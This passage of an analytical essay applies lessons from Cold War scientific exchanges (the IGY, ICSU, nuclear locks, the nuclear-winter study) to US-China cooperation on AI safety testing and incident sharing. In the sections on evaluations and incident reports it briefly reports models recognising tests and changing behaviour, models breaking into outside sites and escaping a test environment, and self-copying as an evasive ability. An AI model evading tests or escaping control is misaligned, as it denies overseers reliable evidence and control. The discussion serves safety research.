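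CSAGI refused to expel Beijing, but its officers felt they could not turn away Taiwan, a member of ICSU. On 12 February Chapman wrote to the Beijing academy that CSAGI intended to invite Taiwan to a regional meeting in Tokyo later that month, provided it sent only scientists and raised no political issues. He hoped China would find this acceptable. The reply of 18 February went out in Zhu Kezhen's name, although Zhu was travelling and had apparently not seen Chapman's letter. It repeated that China would withdraw if CSAGI admitted Taiwan, a position the party's commission had set two days earlier.

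So that the Tokyo meeting could go ahead, the Japanese hosts and CSAGI ruled that Taiwan had not yet joined the IGY and so could not send official delegates. The Taiwanese and American ambassadors protested to the Japanese foreign ministry, but the ruling stood. The Chinese delegation came and chaired two of the twelve working groups.

Once back in Beijing, Zhu Kezhen argued for a softer position. He told foreign ministry officials that the IGY could hardly refuse a member of ICSU with American backing. In letters to Nicolet on 8 April and Chapman on 10 April, he still opposed listing two national committees for China. But he would not object to scientists from Taiwan attending meetings if they acknowledged, even implicitly, that the People's Republic alone represented China abroad. He also offered qualified Chinese geophysicists places on his own committee. Taipei was never likely to accept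 those terms. Wang and Zhang think the letters' tone probably encouraged Chapman to try one more compromise.

In June CSAGI proposed dropping the word "national" from the names of all the participating committees and printing two consecutive entries, "Chinese IGY Committee: Peking" and "Chinese IGY Committee: Taipei". On 26 June Zhu and the heads of the geophysics institute and the weather bureau agreed with the academy's secretary-general to protest strongly but not withdraw. If CSAGI did not give way, they would withhold dues and data, go on measuring at home, and get other countries' results through Moscow. The foreign ministry wanted an ultimatum. Qiao Guanhua, an assistant to Premier Zhou Enlai, took the hardest line there, and the ministry's view prevailed the next day.

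The cable announcing the withdrawal went out on 29 June, again in Zhu's name. In it, Beijing protested both the admission of Taipei and CSAGI's decision to change the name of the "People's Republic of China National IGY Committee" on its own. CSAGI had meant the new name to be harmless, but it made the change late and without Beijing's consent, which gave Beijing a second grievance.

Moscow had brought Beijing in, but Soviet scientists who tried to mediate could not persuade it to return. Zhu Gangkun, a member of China's committee and a former doctoral student of Chapman's, replied in 1958 to the Soviet committee's deputy chairman, thanking him for his "brotherly concern" but rejecting his four conditions (*Letter to the Deputy Chairman of the Soviet Committee of the MGG*, 1958, in translation from the Wilson Center). China would return only if CSAGI expelled Taipei.

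### What the withdrawal cost

The stations kept making observations. The academy decided to share the results only with other socialist countries, but some reached the IGY archive in Moscow and, through it, the Americans. Lloyd Berkner, CSAGI's vice-president, mentioned this in a 1959 speech at a US military college, where he also called the Chinese government "backward" for letting political jargon keep it out of the IGY.

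Most of the loss was on the Chinese side. The IGY committee met nine times in the two years before the withdrawal and only three times after it. With no foreign partners waiting for data, only the groups working on sunspots and the ionosphere kept up their monthly reports. The weather reports stopped after September 1957, and the geomagnetism and seismology groups never submitted any. Wang and Zhang concede that the reports might have lapsed anyway, and the Great Leap Forward soon drew the geophysics institute's best researchers into other work. Still, an international deadline would probably have helped.

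Zhu Kezhen also lost standing. In 1958, at a "self-criticism" session required by the party, he had to list the IGY among the tasks he had failed to carry out. Wang and Zhang argue that hard-line officials now saw scientists like him as naive for thinking science could be kept apart from politics, and that the American intervention therefore weakened the people in Beijing most interested in contact with the West. The academy later forbade its scientists to attend meetings of any body that had Taiwan as a member, even if nobody from Taiwan came. China resumed exchanging earthquake data only in 1972, with Zhou Enlai's personal approval. A 2026 conference paper, *International Data Circulation in the Geosciences*, concludes that China's early exclusion from the data centres constrained the growth of its science.

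China made some gains. The Lhasa observatory and several others that it had built or equipped for the IGY became the core of its geophysical network. In 1985 an international association gave medals to eight Chinese stations for their part in the IGY.

### Could CSAGI have kept China in?

The State Department's prompting did the most damage. Wang and Zhang believe the department was almost certain when it acted that Beijing would leave. CSAGI could not control the department, but its own best chance to keep Beijing from leaving probably came in September 1955, when it answered Zhu's plain condition with a statement of principle and a piece of news. At that time Taipei showed no interest in the IGY, and Beijing had spent little on it. CSAGI could have told Zhu that any member of ICSU was free to join and asked what form of listing Beijing would accept. Beijing might well have refused, given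 what the party had already decided, but CSAGI would then have had twenty-one months to negotiate before the opening, with the Soviets eager to help.

A closing date might also have worked. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the IGY, CSAGI had set May 1954 as the deadline for national programmes. Beijing missed it by more than a year, so CSAGI could not fairly have held Taipei to it. But CSAGI could have set a second and final date once Beijing had joined. Taipei's application at the end of 1956 would then have failed under a rule that applied to everyone. In Tokyo, a similar procedural ground held up against protests from two ambassadors, though it covered only a single meeting. The Americans, who ran the largest national programme, might have pushed harder over the whole IGY.

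### Nondiscrimination and free circulation

In October 1958 ICSU's general assembly adopted a rule of political nondiscrimination, under which a union's admission of an academy was to have "no implication" for the recognition of any government. The physicists' union, IUPAP, applied the rule in 1960 by admitting East Germany over the objections of West German physicists, according to a chapter in *Globalizing Physics*. IUPAP also offered places to the physical societies of both Beijing and Taipei, but Beijing refused after Taipei accepted. Although the rule protected unions from the charge of taking sides, it did not resolve Beijing's complaint that listing two equal entries for China was itself taking a side.

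The astronomers had the same dispute, with an added threat. *The China crisis* (Liu 2018) recounts how American astronomers wanted to hold the 1961 assembly of the International Astronomical Union in Berkeley. Wallace Brode, the State Department's science adviser, demanded that the union first admit Taiwan, which had few astronomers if any. Liu, a mainland astronomer, calls this a plot and takes Beijing's side, but the passage on Brode comes from a memoir published by the US National Academy of Sciences. Several leading American scientists also opposed the demand. The union's executive put off the decision until after its 1958 meeting in Moscow, then admitted Taiwan by five votes to two. Beijing left in 1960 and stayed away for two decades. *China and the International Astronomical Union* (Montmerle and Zhou) describes the same rupture in all the scientific unions.

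Brode could make such a demand because a government that hosts a congress controls who enters the country. In the early 1950s the United States used the McCarran Act to keep out many foreign scientists suspected of communist ties. An international congress of geneticists responded by asking that no future congress meet in a country likely to refuse scientists entry over nationality or politics. Time's *Science* took the resolution to be aimed at the United States. ICSU came to call this principle the free circulation of scientists, meaning that they may take part in international science whatever their country or politics.

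ICSU adopted the principle after the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. East Germans needed a special document from a Western allied office in Berlin to visit NATO countries, and the office almost stopped issuing it. No East German physicist could attend a semiconductor conference that IUPAP sponsored in Exeter in July 1962. Homi Bhabha, the Indian president of IUPAP, wrote to NATO's science adviser, who never replied. According to Physics Today's *ICSU and IUPAP* (1964), ICSU resolved in Vienna in November 1963 to take "all measures within its powers" to ensure that members' representatives could attend its meetings. It also set up a standing committee on the subject.

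The resolution does not seem to have opened the border. The Danish ambassador complained that the physicist Gustav Hertz had been unable to travel to Copenhagen to present a medal to Niels Bohr's wife, the West German ambassador proposed terms, and NATO then eased the ban. Scientists got results when their own governments found the restriction embarrassing. The chapter's view is that the physicists helped draw attention to the ban but did not end it.

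In 1963 the Western powers offered to admit East German scientists in joint "all-German" delegations. The East German authorities called this discriminatory and refused exit permits to nine crystallographers. An organiser who has secured entry visas still needs the scientists' own government to let them leave.

By 1974 the unions had a stronger way to press host countries for visas. The International Council of Scientific Unions (1974) recommended that a union, before arranging a meeting, obtain a written assurance from the local organisers that their country would grant visas. Scientists were to apply at least three months ahead. If the host had neither issued nor promised the visas a month before the meeting, the union should withdraw its sponsorship and hold no more meetings in that country until matters improved. The local organisers therefore had a reason to lobby their government, since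 they could lose the conference.

The threat is weaker against a large meeting that is close to opening. In 1987, about six months before hosting the geophysicists' assembly, Canada began requiring South African scientists to apply in person at a Canadian embassy outside their own country. The assembly met in Canada anyway, and IUGG's *Resolution (1987): Free circulation of scientists* (1987) only expressed "great concern" at the discrimination.

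### Seating Beijing and Taipei together

In Toronto in 1979, the international biochemists' union, scientists from Taiwan and leaders of the Chinese Biochemical Society agreed that the Beijing society would join under its own name, while Taiwan's scientists stayed on as "The Biochemical Society located in Taipei, China". Both appeared under the heading of China. According to Zhang and Wang, many ICSU unions soon adopted the arrangement.

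The astronomers worked out the details in Montreal in August 1979. *Letters Exchanged Between Professor A. Blaauw and Professor Y.C. Chang* (Blaauw and Chang, 1979) starts from the principle of one China that included both the mainland and Taiwan. It provides for two adhering bodies "for the time being", each paying its own share of the dues and sending its own voting representative. Finding a name for the Taiwanese body took until 1980. The International Astronomical Union's *XVIIIth General Assembly* (1982) ratified the double listing "as a temporary measure", and it remains in place.

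ICSU itself asked Academia Sinica to use the name "The Academy located in Taipei". The academy agreed so that it could keep its seat, but went on using its old name in its own papers, and its scientists were still arguing with Taiwan's diplomats about the concession as late as 1987. The new name did not keep Taiwan's scientists from ICSU's top post. The academy's former president, Lee Yuan-tseh, was elected as ICSU's next president, and at a press conference about his election the academy's president called the name a political compromise (Taipei Times, 2008).

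The formula is close to Chapman's June 1957 offer of two bodies distinguished by their cities, but it explicitly placed both under a single China, as Beijing had insisted throughout. The larger change was political. Beijing had taken over China's seat at the United Nations in 1971, Richard Nixon had visited in 1972, and some unions expelled Taiwan in the late 1970s when the mainland joined. Beijing could be more generous once it was clearly winning the dispute. Even then, the formula did not take effect automatically. The crystallographers' union seated Taipei only in 1996, when, according to the IUCr (1996), the Taiwanese delegate thanked the Beijing academy for agreeing to the necessary change in the statutes.

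The International Science Council (ISC) inherited this settlement and still lists "The Academy of Sciences located in Taipei" among its members. China is well established there too. The China Association for Science and Technology's *Chinese Scientist elected as Vice President of ISC* (2025) reports that Zhu Yongguan, an environmental scientist, became the council's vice-president for membership. This is a practical reason to put a committee on AI testing under the ISC. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so somebody will eventually propose a Taiwanese expert. A new organisation would have to negotiate the wording, while an ISC committee could use wording that both sides have accepted for decades.

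### Sanctions lists and the NeurIPS dispute

The first serious quarrel over membership in AI was about US sanctions, not Taiwan. On 23 March 2026 the AI conference NeurIPS published a handbook for authors that barred papers from institutions under US sanctions. The handbook linked to a search tool run by the Office of Foreign Assets Control, the part of the US Treasury that administers sanctions. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* explains that the tool covers more restrictions than NeurIPS was obliged to follow.

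American lists of Chinese companies impose different restrictions. Americans may not do business with anyone on the Treasury's main list, the Specially Designated Nationals. A separate Treasury list, which has included Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC since 2021, only stops Americans from investing in the listed companies. The search tool covers both. The two are easy to confuse, and Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) described the rule as applying to the main list. In effect, NeurIPS had treated a ban on buying companies' shares as a ban on accepting their papers.

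The Chinese reaction was fast. Senior researchers resigned as reviewers, and the China Computer Federation called on its members to stay away unless the rule changed. On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology announced a boycott and condemned NeurIPS for bringing "political hegemony" into academic exchange (Tang, 2026, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*). According to a blog analysis, *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), the association said it would stop paying for Chinese scholars to attend and would no longer count NeurIPS papers in its evaluations.

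NeurIPS backed down within days. It replaced the link and apologized, blaming a miscommunication with its lawyers and denying that it had intended to go beyond its legal obligations. The Daily Perspective's *When Politics Invades the Lab* (2026) recalls a similar reversal in 2019, when the engineers' society IEEE barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers and lifted the ban within about a week. Three weeks after the NeurIPS reversal, The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) found that the backlash was still spreading through Chinese academia.

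NeurIPS had made a mistake it could correct, whereas CSAGI had lost China because it could not give Beijing what it wanted without expelling a member. Still, the speed of the response to NeurIPS suggests that Chinese scientific bodies will act together if they believe a conference is enforcing American policy, and that an organiser may have only a few days to put things right. The ISC could not have helped much, because NeurIPS is not a member and so was not bound by the council's nondiscrimination rule. ICSU, the ISC's predecessor, opposed boycotts on principle, a position that unions had to reconsider after 2022 over their Russian members, but the boycott of NeurIPS came from the ISC's own Chinese member.

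NeurIPS, like any organiser subject to American law, still has to refuse institutions on the main list. The US Commerce Department's Entity List may cause more difficulty for a working group on AI safety. Suppliers need a licence to send American technology to a body on that list, and licences are often hard to get. The list includes universities with defence ties, such as Harbin Institute of Technology, which lost access to the American software MATLAB in 2020. In 2025 the department added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Zhipu AI, whose chief executive had signed one of the International Dialogues' statements. The rules do not generally cover published research, so Americans can discuss published work with a Zhipu engineer. But a group set up to compare testing methods will also want to share unpublished testing software, which could require a licence.

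### Visas, travel warnings and where to meet

Both governments make visits harder. Under a proclamation that Trump signed in May 2020 and Biden left in force, the United States refuses visas to Chinese graduate students and researchers linked to institutions that it believes support China's military. It has never published a full list of those institutions, so an invited scientist may not know in advance whether the rule applies. The State Department has warned Americans that Chinese authorities sometimes impose exit bans, which stop visitors from leaving. It softened its general advice on China in November 2024 but kept that warning.

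In April 2025 two Chinese ministries warned tourists and students about the risks of going to the United States. Earlier that year, American newspapers reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and company founders to avoid the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets or be arrested. Many scientists at Chinese state institutes also need their employer's permission for each foreign trip, so, like the East Germans in 1963, they need more than a visa to attend a meeting abroad.

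Some organisers have already adapted to visa difficulties. NeurIPS added a second official site in Mexico City in 2025, partly because some attendees had struggled to get visas for the United States. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have met in Britain, Italy and China but not in the United States, and the Brookings and Tsinghua teams hold their in-person talks in third countries. Organisers can choose these locations without having to say that visas are the reason.

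The rules of the old unions survive in a milder form. The International Science Council expects its members to run meetings free of discrimination by citizenship or political opinion. It advises them to ask a government for assurances on visas before choosing its country as host, and to give travellers at least six months' notice. If visas fail to arrive, the sponsoring member should intervene with the authorities and inform the council's committee on freedom in science. The guidance does not mention the withdrawal of sponsorship that ICSU recommended in 1974. IUPAP proposed a resolution against visa denials for the council's assembly in January 2025, evidently because physicists thought the problem was growing. The council's *Proposed ISC Resolution Free movement* (2025) calls denials on grounds of nationality "unacceptable" and promises a campaign against them, but attaches no penalty.

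Online meetings don't require visas, but the ISC notes that some states restrict their scientists' participation in them too, often citing national security. Video calls are also poorly suited to the cautious conversations that Pugwash's first participants valued.

### What an organiser can settle in advance

Organisers should first decide whether members will be individuals or institutions, because much else depends on it. Individual members need no flags or national committees, and since the late 1970s mainland academics have generally been free to attend meetings where Taiwanese scientists appear only as individuals and nothing implies two Chinas. Individual membership also makes it easier to invite a company engineer whose employer belongs to no academy. However, individuals cannot commit their laboratories to do work. For a small group on testing methods, a reasonable compromise would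 be to invite people by name and ask each institution separately, in writing, to let them carry out the agreed tests. Individual membership does not remove legal restrictions, since a sanctioned company's employee still works for that company. The organiser's lawyer should check the exact sanctions list and what it forbids before the invitations go out, not afterwards as NeurIPS did.

Names are easier to settle early than to change later. The simplest practice is to list every participant by personal name, institution and city, and to leave out countries. If an organiser does this for everyone from the first announcement, neither Beijing nor Taipei has to make a concession. CSAGI suggested something similar, dropping "national", but only in the last month, after the Beijing committee had worked under its full title for two years. If the group later needs institutional members, it can borrow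 the ISC's wording.

The organiser should also write down how it will handle late requests to join, and who decides. If a prospective member sets a condition, as Zhu did in 1955, the organiser should answer clearly, even when the answer is no. A Chinese institute that learns at the start that the group may admit a Taiwanese expert can raise the question with its ministry while little is at stake. If it learns this a month before the first joint test, the ministry will probably make the decision for it, and quickly.

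A neutral venue can make entry easier, but it does not exempt Americans from their own country's laws. Singapore, for example, admits Americans and Chinese without much trouble, but Americans remain subject to US sanctions and export rules wherever they travel. The same rules bind an organisation registered in the United States. Placing the secretariat elsewhere, for example with the ISC in Paris, avoids the restrictions on the organisation but not those on individual Americans. Entry is easier to fix, and a group of twenty can use the 1974 rule more credibly than an assembly of thousands because it can more easily meet somewhere else if the host has not promised every visa a month ahead.

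## Choosing subjects that rivals can safely discuss

A subject suits rivals if sharing knowledge about it makes both sides safer without helping a rival build something more dangerous or exposing a secret. Few subjects fully meet these conditions, so the organiser usually has to decide which part of a subject to share.

### What Cold War scientists shared

The organisers of the IGY gave priority to problems that called for measurements in many places at once, such as the course of a magnetic storm, or in places that few countries could reach alone, such as Antarctica. Each participant therefore got back far more data than it contributed. Many of these fields had military uses. Knowledge of the ionosphere improves long-range radio, and precise gravity measurements help aim missiles. The organisers included these fields but asked members for measurements of the Earth and its surroundings, not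 for details of the engineering used to make them. A Soviet scientist could report what a satellite's instruments had recorded without explaining the rocket that launched it.

Nuclear weapons were a harder subject. By the early 1960s American engineers had developed the permissive action link, a coded lock that stops anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. An unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans, so the United States had good reason to want similar locks on Soviet weapons. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the American locks in a public speech in December 1962. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that Washington also shared basic designs with Moscow, and could do so because the early locks were simple enough to explain without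 revealing weapon secrets. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) says that past contact between specialists can be critical to this kind of cooperation.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared this case with later American efforts, some of them failures, to cooperate on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises his finding that the outcome depended on how complex the technology was and how much the two sides trusted each other. The idea of a lock is quick to explain, but building an advanced lock into a warhead takes detailed knowledge of that warhead, so the two sides must work closely together and each risks exposing secrets.

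Guarding nuclear material is easier to discuss, since a better inventory reveals little about a weapon. In 2016 the United States and China opened a centre for nuclear security near Beijing. Their rivalry has since derailed official work on the subject, but experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that helped host the meeting.

### An assessment of nuclear war

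In 1982 the unions took on a more political subject, the effects of nuclear war. Earlier that year the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks had suggested that smoke from burning cities and forests could block enough sunlight to change the weather. In June the Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE), which belonged to ICSU, declared nuclear war the greatest hazard facing humanity. In September ICSU's general assembly asked for a report on the effects of such a war that would be "unemotional, nonpolitical, authoritative and readily understandable". SCOPE's *Ecological and Agricultural Effects* describes how about 300 scientists from more than 30 countries produced the report.

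The geographer Gilbert White, one of two Americans on the nine-member steering committee, recalled in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers interview *Gilbert F. White* that organising the study took a year because the committee would not begin without both American and Soviet participation. The Soviet Academy had one seat on the committee and hosted a workshop in Leningrad. *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War*, the volume on the atmosphere by Pittock, Ackerman and colleagues, lists the Soviet modellers Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgy Golitsyn among its collaborators. Two of its five lead authors worked at Lawrence Livermore, a laboratory that designs American nuclear weapons.

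The committee agreed from the outset to leave out public policy, and it left the direct medical effects to the World Health Organization. It based its estimates on conditions such as a given mass of smoke in the air or a spell of freezing weather, rather than on a particular war. It did this because war scenarios are speculative, but it also meant that nobody from Livermore or Moscow had to discuss targets.

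SCOPE released the results in September 1985. The authors concluded that a major nuclear war could sharply reduce light and temperature over large regions within days, and that the indirect effects might do more damage worldwide than the explosions. Farming and food distribution were so vulnerable that people in countries far from the fighting could starve. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Nuclear Winter’ Seen Killing More Than Atomic Blasts* (1985) reported that the famine could kill billions. The authors themselves gave no single estimate and set out the points on which they still disagreed.

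Some in the American defence establishment suspected a propaganda exercise. *Soviet Exploitation of the "Nuclear Winter" Hypothesis* (Goure, 1985), a study sponsored by the Defense Nuclear Agency, examined how Soviet scientists used the hypothesis and whether they had confirmed it independently. There were grounds for doubt, because Aleksandrov had adapted his model from an obsolete American one. However, the US National Research Council and the Royal Society of Canada reached similar conclusions in separate studies, so the result did not depend on Soviet calculations. The subject was a good choice because it taught both countries about a shared danger without teaching either how to build a better weapon, although it could not stop Moscow from quoting the findings selectively.

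### From assessing AI to choosing joint research

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, is already an assessment of this kind for AI. It summarises the evidence on the risks of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. It grew out of the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit, and 30 countries, including the United States and China, took part in the interim version of May 2024. The report describes an "evidence dilemma", in which early precautions may prove unnecessary but waiting for proof may leave people exposed. The nuclear war study was easier in one respect, because its physics was mostly public, while much of the best evidence about AI is inside companies. An assessment based on published work reveals little that is secret, but it will tend to lag behind the newest models.

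Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) came out of a meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026, a few days after the Beijing summit. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and from Alibaba, Huawei and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. They argue that some safety research is an "area of mutual interest", which developers can share without losing much competitive advantage, as Boeing and Airbus do with information on aviation safety.

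The contributors take this idea partly from Bucknall and colleagues, who test each subject more systematically. Bucknall and colleagues ask whether working on it with a rival would advance the most capable AI everywhere, help the rival in particular, or reveal other national secrets, such as weaknesses in a power grid. They also ask whether it would let a dishonest partner do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software. They apply these questions to four areas. Verification means checking claims about an AI system or data centre, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. Protocols are written procedures and standards. Infrastructure covers shared software and computers for safety research, and evaluations are tests of what a model can do or tends to do.

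| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Advances the rival | Exposes other secrets | Opens the way to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

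Protocols are the most suitable subject because people writing a standard mostly record what they all already know. The danger is political, since countries sometimes use standards bodies to favour their own companies. In verification, a partner might build in a back door that lets it fake compliance later. The authors would counter this by developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. Inspectors could also learn too much about a data centre. To limit this, the authors suggest following the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew unarmed observation planes over each other's territory, but the planes carried only certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

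These grades are the authors' judgments. None of the 22 authors gives a Chinese affiliation, and Chinese scientists might well see some risks differently, such as those of letting foreigners inspect data centres. More importantly, the grades cover only half of the test, because the authors deliberately leave the benefits of each area for later work. A protocol that records common knowledge is safe to write but may not teach anyone much. The authors do not want rivals to avoid the two riskier areas altogether. The Singapore contributors go further and cite the paper in support of cooperating on risk evaluations, which the paper places among the more difficult subjects.

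### Shared concerns and subjects to leave out

A subject for dialogue should interest both sides as well as be safe to discuss. For *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues looked for common concerns in 44 policy and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, which they read in the original languages. They sorted 430 passages by type of risk and type of governance, then graded how far the two countries' views overlapped. Overlap was strong on unreliable systems, users' lack of information about the AI they deal with, using AI to improve safety, and consulting companies, experts and the public. It was moderate on dangerous capabilities, testing and cybersecurity, and weak on privacy and legal liability.

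So the two countries seem to agree more readily about ordinary product safety than about the risks that lead people to propose a special channel. Even where they use similar words, they may be testing for different things. The Americans wanted to know whether a model makes it easier to build a chemical weapon. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, tested for hazardous chemicals as a type of illegal content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. The study is dated, because it uses documents collected in April 2024 and relies heavily on a Biden executive order that Trump has since rescinded. It also includes no formal measure of how consistently different readers classified the passages.

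Siddiqui and colleagues recommend dividing the topics among different forums. Governments would discuss testing for abilities that matter to national security and keeping advanced models from non-state groups. Standards bodies would deal with commercial reliability, and scientists' dialogues could discuss how to use AI to test other AI.

Guest and Williams drew up their 2024 list of topics to limit the risk of leaks. They favour published research, lessons from regulation, company safety practices and the wording of red lines. They also point out that the choice of subject can reveal information. If American participants keep returning to cyberattacks, Chinese participants may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that an unreleased American model has become good at carrying them out. An agenda that both sides agree in advance and keep to is therefore safer than one that follows the participants'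 latest worries.

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose a shorter list of topics for the official dialogue: cyberattacks; biological, chemical and nuclear weapons; and reliability failures that could damage critical infrastructure. They would leave out export controls, Chinese access to American models, and pressure on China to stop publishing its models for anyone to download, but would keep discussion of how to make such open models more secure.

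This advice suits scientists even better than officials, since scientists cannot lift export controls. But while the controls remain, Chinese institutes, which have fewer chips and no access to the best American models, may ask what they gain from helping to make AI safer. Organisers need an answer, and useful testing tools would be a better one than a promise to keep politics out of the discussion.

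### Evaluation methods

Each country gains if the other's developers discover a model's dangerous abilities before releasing it. But testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon requires specialist knowledge of such weapons. Testers also try to get the best performance from a model, and their techniques can be useful to developers. For example, telling language models to "think step by step" improved their results on many tasks, and some developers later built this approach into their reasoning models.

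A working group could begin with the software that runs the tests. Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot are general testing platforms, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes has used both in a pilot exercise. Bucknall and colleagues think such platforms probably reveal nothing sensitive. The group could then agree on what a test report must contain. The Singapore contributors suggest including the version of the system, its environment, the task, how testers drew out the model's abilities, and what they counted as success.

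Another suitable subject is why tests mislead, since neither country benefits from tests that a model can fool. According to Singapore AISI, some models can now recognise a test and change their behaviour. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found this so often in Anthropic's Claude 4.6 that it could not offer reliable evidence of whether the model's aims matched its developers' intentions.

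Scientists should not share test questions about weapons, or the techniques for drawing out answers, with their rivals. Guest and Williams also distinguish offensive abilities, such as knowing how to build a bioweapon, from evasive ones, such as a model copying itself to a server its developer does not control. In 2024 they favored sharing methods of testing for evasion, because they found it hard to imagine a rival turning that ability into a weapon. The distinction has since become less clear. The Singapore contributors count cyberattacks among the abilities that could let a model escape human control, and the models that broke into outside sites in 2026 showed how closely hacking and escape can be connected. A test for escape may therefore also test for hacking, so the group should decide separately whether to share each evasion test.

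### Incident reports

Reports of past failures come closer to fully passing the test. RAND considers incident reporting and risk management safer topics than technical cooperation. Public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, so they miss most of what happens inside companies. A common definition of an incident would let each country compare its records with the other's. If the governments chose, they could also use it for the incident channel they agreed to in September.

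A full account of how an unreleased model escaped its test environment shows a rival what that model can do and may contain a working method of attack. A useful report on the 2026 break-ins would cover the model's instructions, which safeguard failed, how long staff took to notice and what they changed. It would leave out the training methods, and it would leave out the flaw the model exploited at least until the software's owner had fixed it.

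Timing can also reveal information. Guest and Williams note that a developer who suddenly tightens its precautions may appear to have built something more dangerous. If companies reported on a fixed schedule, even when they had nothing to report, the date of a report would reveal little. Scientists could use incidents that are already public to agree on a reporting form and a severity scale. Urgent warnings should go through officials, because a scientific committee that meets a few times a year cannot handle an attack in progress.

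### Safeguards against biological misuse

Both governments worry about non-state groups using powerful AI, and an epidemic would not stop at either country's border. Discussing biological risks could therefore greatly benefit both countries, but could also do great harm if participants share the wrong details. The Singapore contributors report that models already outperform PhD-level experts at helping with virology lab procedures, and that several developers can no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse. They put open models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, and almost all Chinese models are open, so American safety depends partly on what Chinese developers do before release.

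Developers can keep dangerous material out of a model's training data, and can try to make a model unlearn it so thoroughly that further training does not bring it back. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders. Each safeguard has details that would help an attacker. For example, a filter needs a description of what is dangerous. An uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without AI, can also show an attacker where AI helps most.

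A group can share a method without sharing the dangerous details. For instance, researchers from both countries could test an unlearning technique on a harmless subject, try to restore the knowledge it removed, and publish the results. Each side would then apply the technique to real hazards at home. They could also agree on how to check that DNA suppliers screen their orders, and leave the list of dangerous sequences to health and security authorities. They would need to settle early whether a test measures forbidden answers or practical help to an attacker, because Siddiqui and colleagues found a difference between the two.

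### When safety research improves capability

Critics of such exchanges object that research meant to make AI safer often also makes it more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training then favours the ones they prefer. This makes models easier to steer, which reduces some risks but also makes the models more useful for any purpose, including a military one. Guest and Williams add that research into how models work internally seems to have contributed to models that can handle longer texts, and that tests of whether a model can copy itself may help people build better autonomous agents.

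One answer is to choose fields with small side effects. Guest and Williams suggest detecting unusual behaviour, discouraging models from seeking power, and making systems safe when they interact with each other. The last suits the two countries particularly well, because American and Chinese AI agents will interact online whatever their governments decide, and neither country can study both sides alone. In the "flash crash" of 2010, even fairly simple trading programs damaged financial markets by reacting to one another.

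Another reply is that a meeting adds little to what is already public. American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries, and discussing published work teaches a rival little. This is a strong argument for starting with published work, but it doesn't apply to unpublished techniques, which may be the most valuable. Guest and Williams concede that many technical safety insights would probably spread some capability if shared.

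The nuclear locks also give defenders of cooperation a partial precedent, since a safer rival was worth having even though the rival benefited. But a good safeguard may persuade an AI company to release a model sooner, while a lock gave the Soviet Union no reason to fire its missiles sooner. Hatz cites modelling by Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety can increase risk by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems faster. A shared technique therefore helps most when developers also adopt a rule on when to delay release, such as the capability thresholds that the International Dialogues have proposed.

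Some techniques will still be borderline, and scientists should not rule on them during a meeting. An organiser can ask participants to have their own institutions clear papers and software beforehand. The company or laboratory that stands to lose something then makes the decision, and its lawyers can check whether the exchange needs an export licence.

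## Setting up an exchange of data

Once two rivals agree on what they can share, they still have to decide where to keep it, who must deposit what and by when, and what to do if one side holds something back. The organisers of the International Geophysical Year (IGY) settled these questions for more than 2,400 stations by creating a system of archives called the World Data Centers. An archive of AI incidents or test results could borrow most of the centers' rules, but it would be harder to fill because AI companies have less to gain from each other's records than geophysicists did.

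### Why there were several copies

James (2025) writes in *Data Crunching in the International Geophysical Year (1957-1958)* that many records from the previous polar year, 1932–33, had a single holder, on either the Allied or the Axis side, when the Second World War began. Researchers largely lost access to them, and some disappeared. Just after the war broke out, geophysicists meeting in Washington agreed to collect the magnetic records at two offices, one there and one in Copenhagen.

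CSAGI, the IGY's committee, invited national academies to set up archives at their own expense. The American and Soviet academies each offered to cover every field, and their archives became World Data Center A and World Data Center B. Others took on single fields under the letter C. The *Foreword* to a 1957 issue of the journal Polar Record lists Denmark and Japan for geomagnetism, Britain for glaciology and the World Meteorological Organization for weather. It gives three centres per field as the minimum, but the World Data Center for Geomagnetism, Kyoto, counts four for geomagnetism and only two for oceanography. CSAGI approved the final plans in Brussels in April 1957, less than three months before the observations began.

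CSAGI's reasons for the duplication were that a disaster might destroy one centre and that researchers would find a nearby one easier to use. Keeping copies in both countries also had a political advantage, because neither government could cut off the other's scientists simply by closing its own archive.

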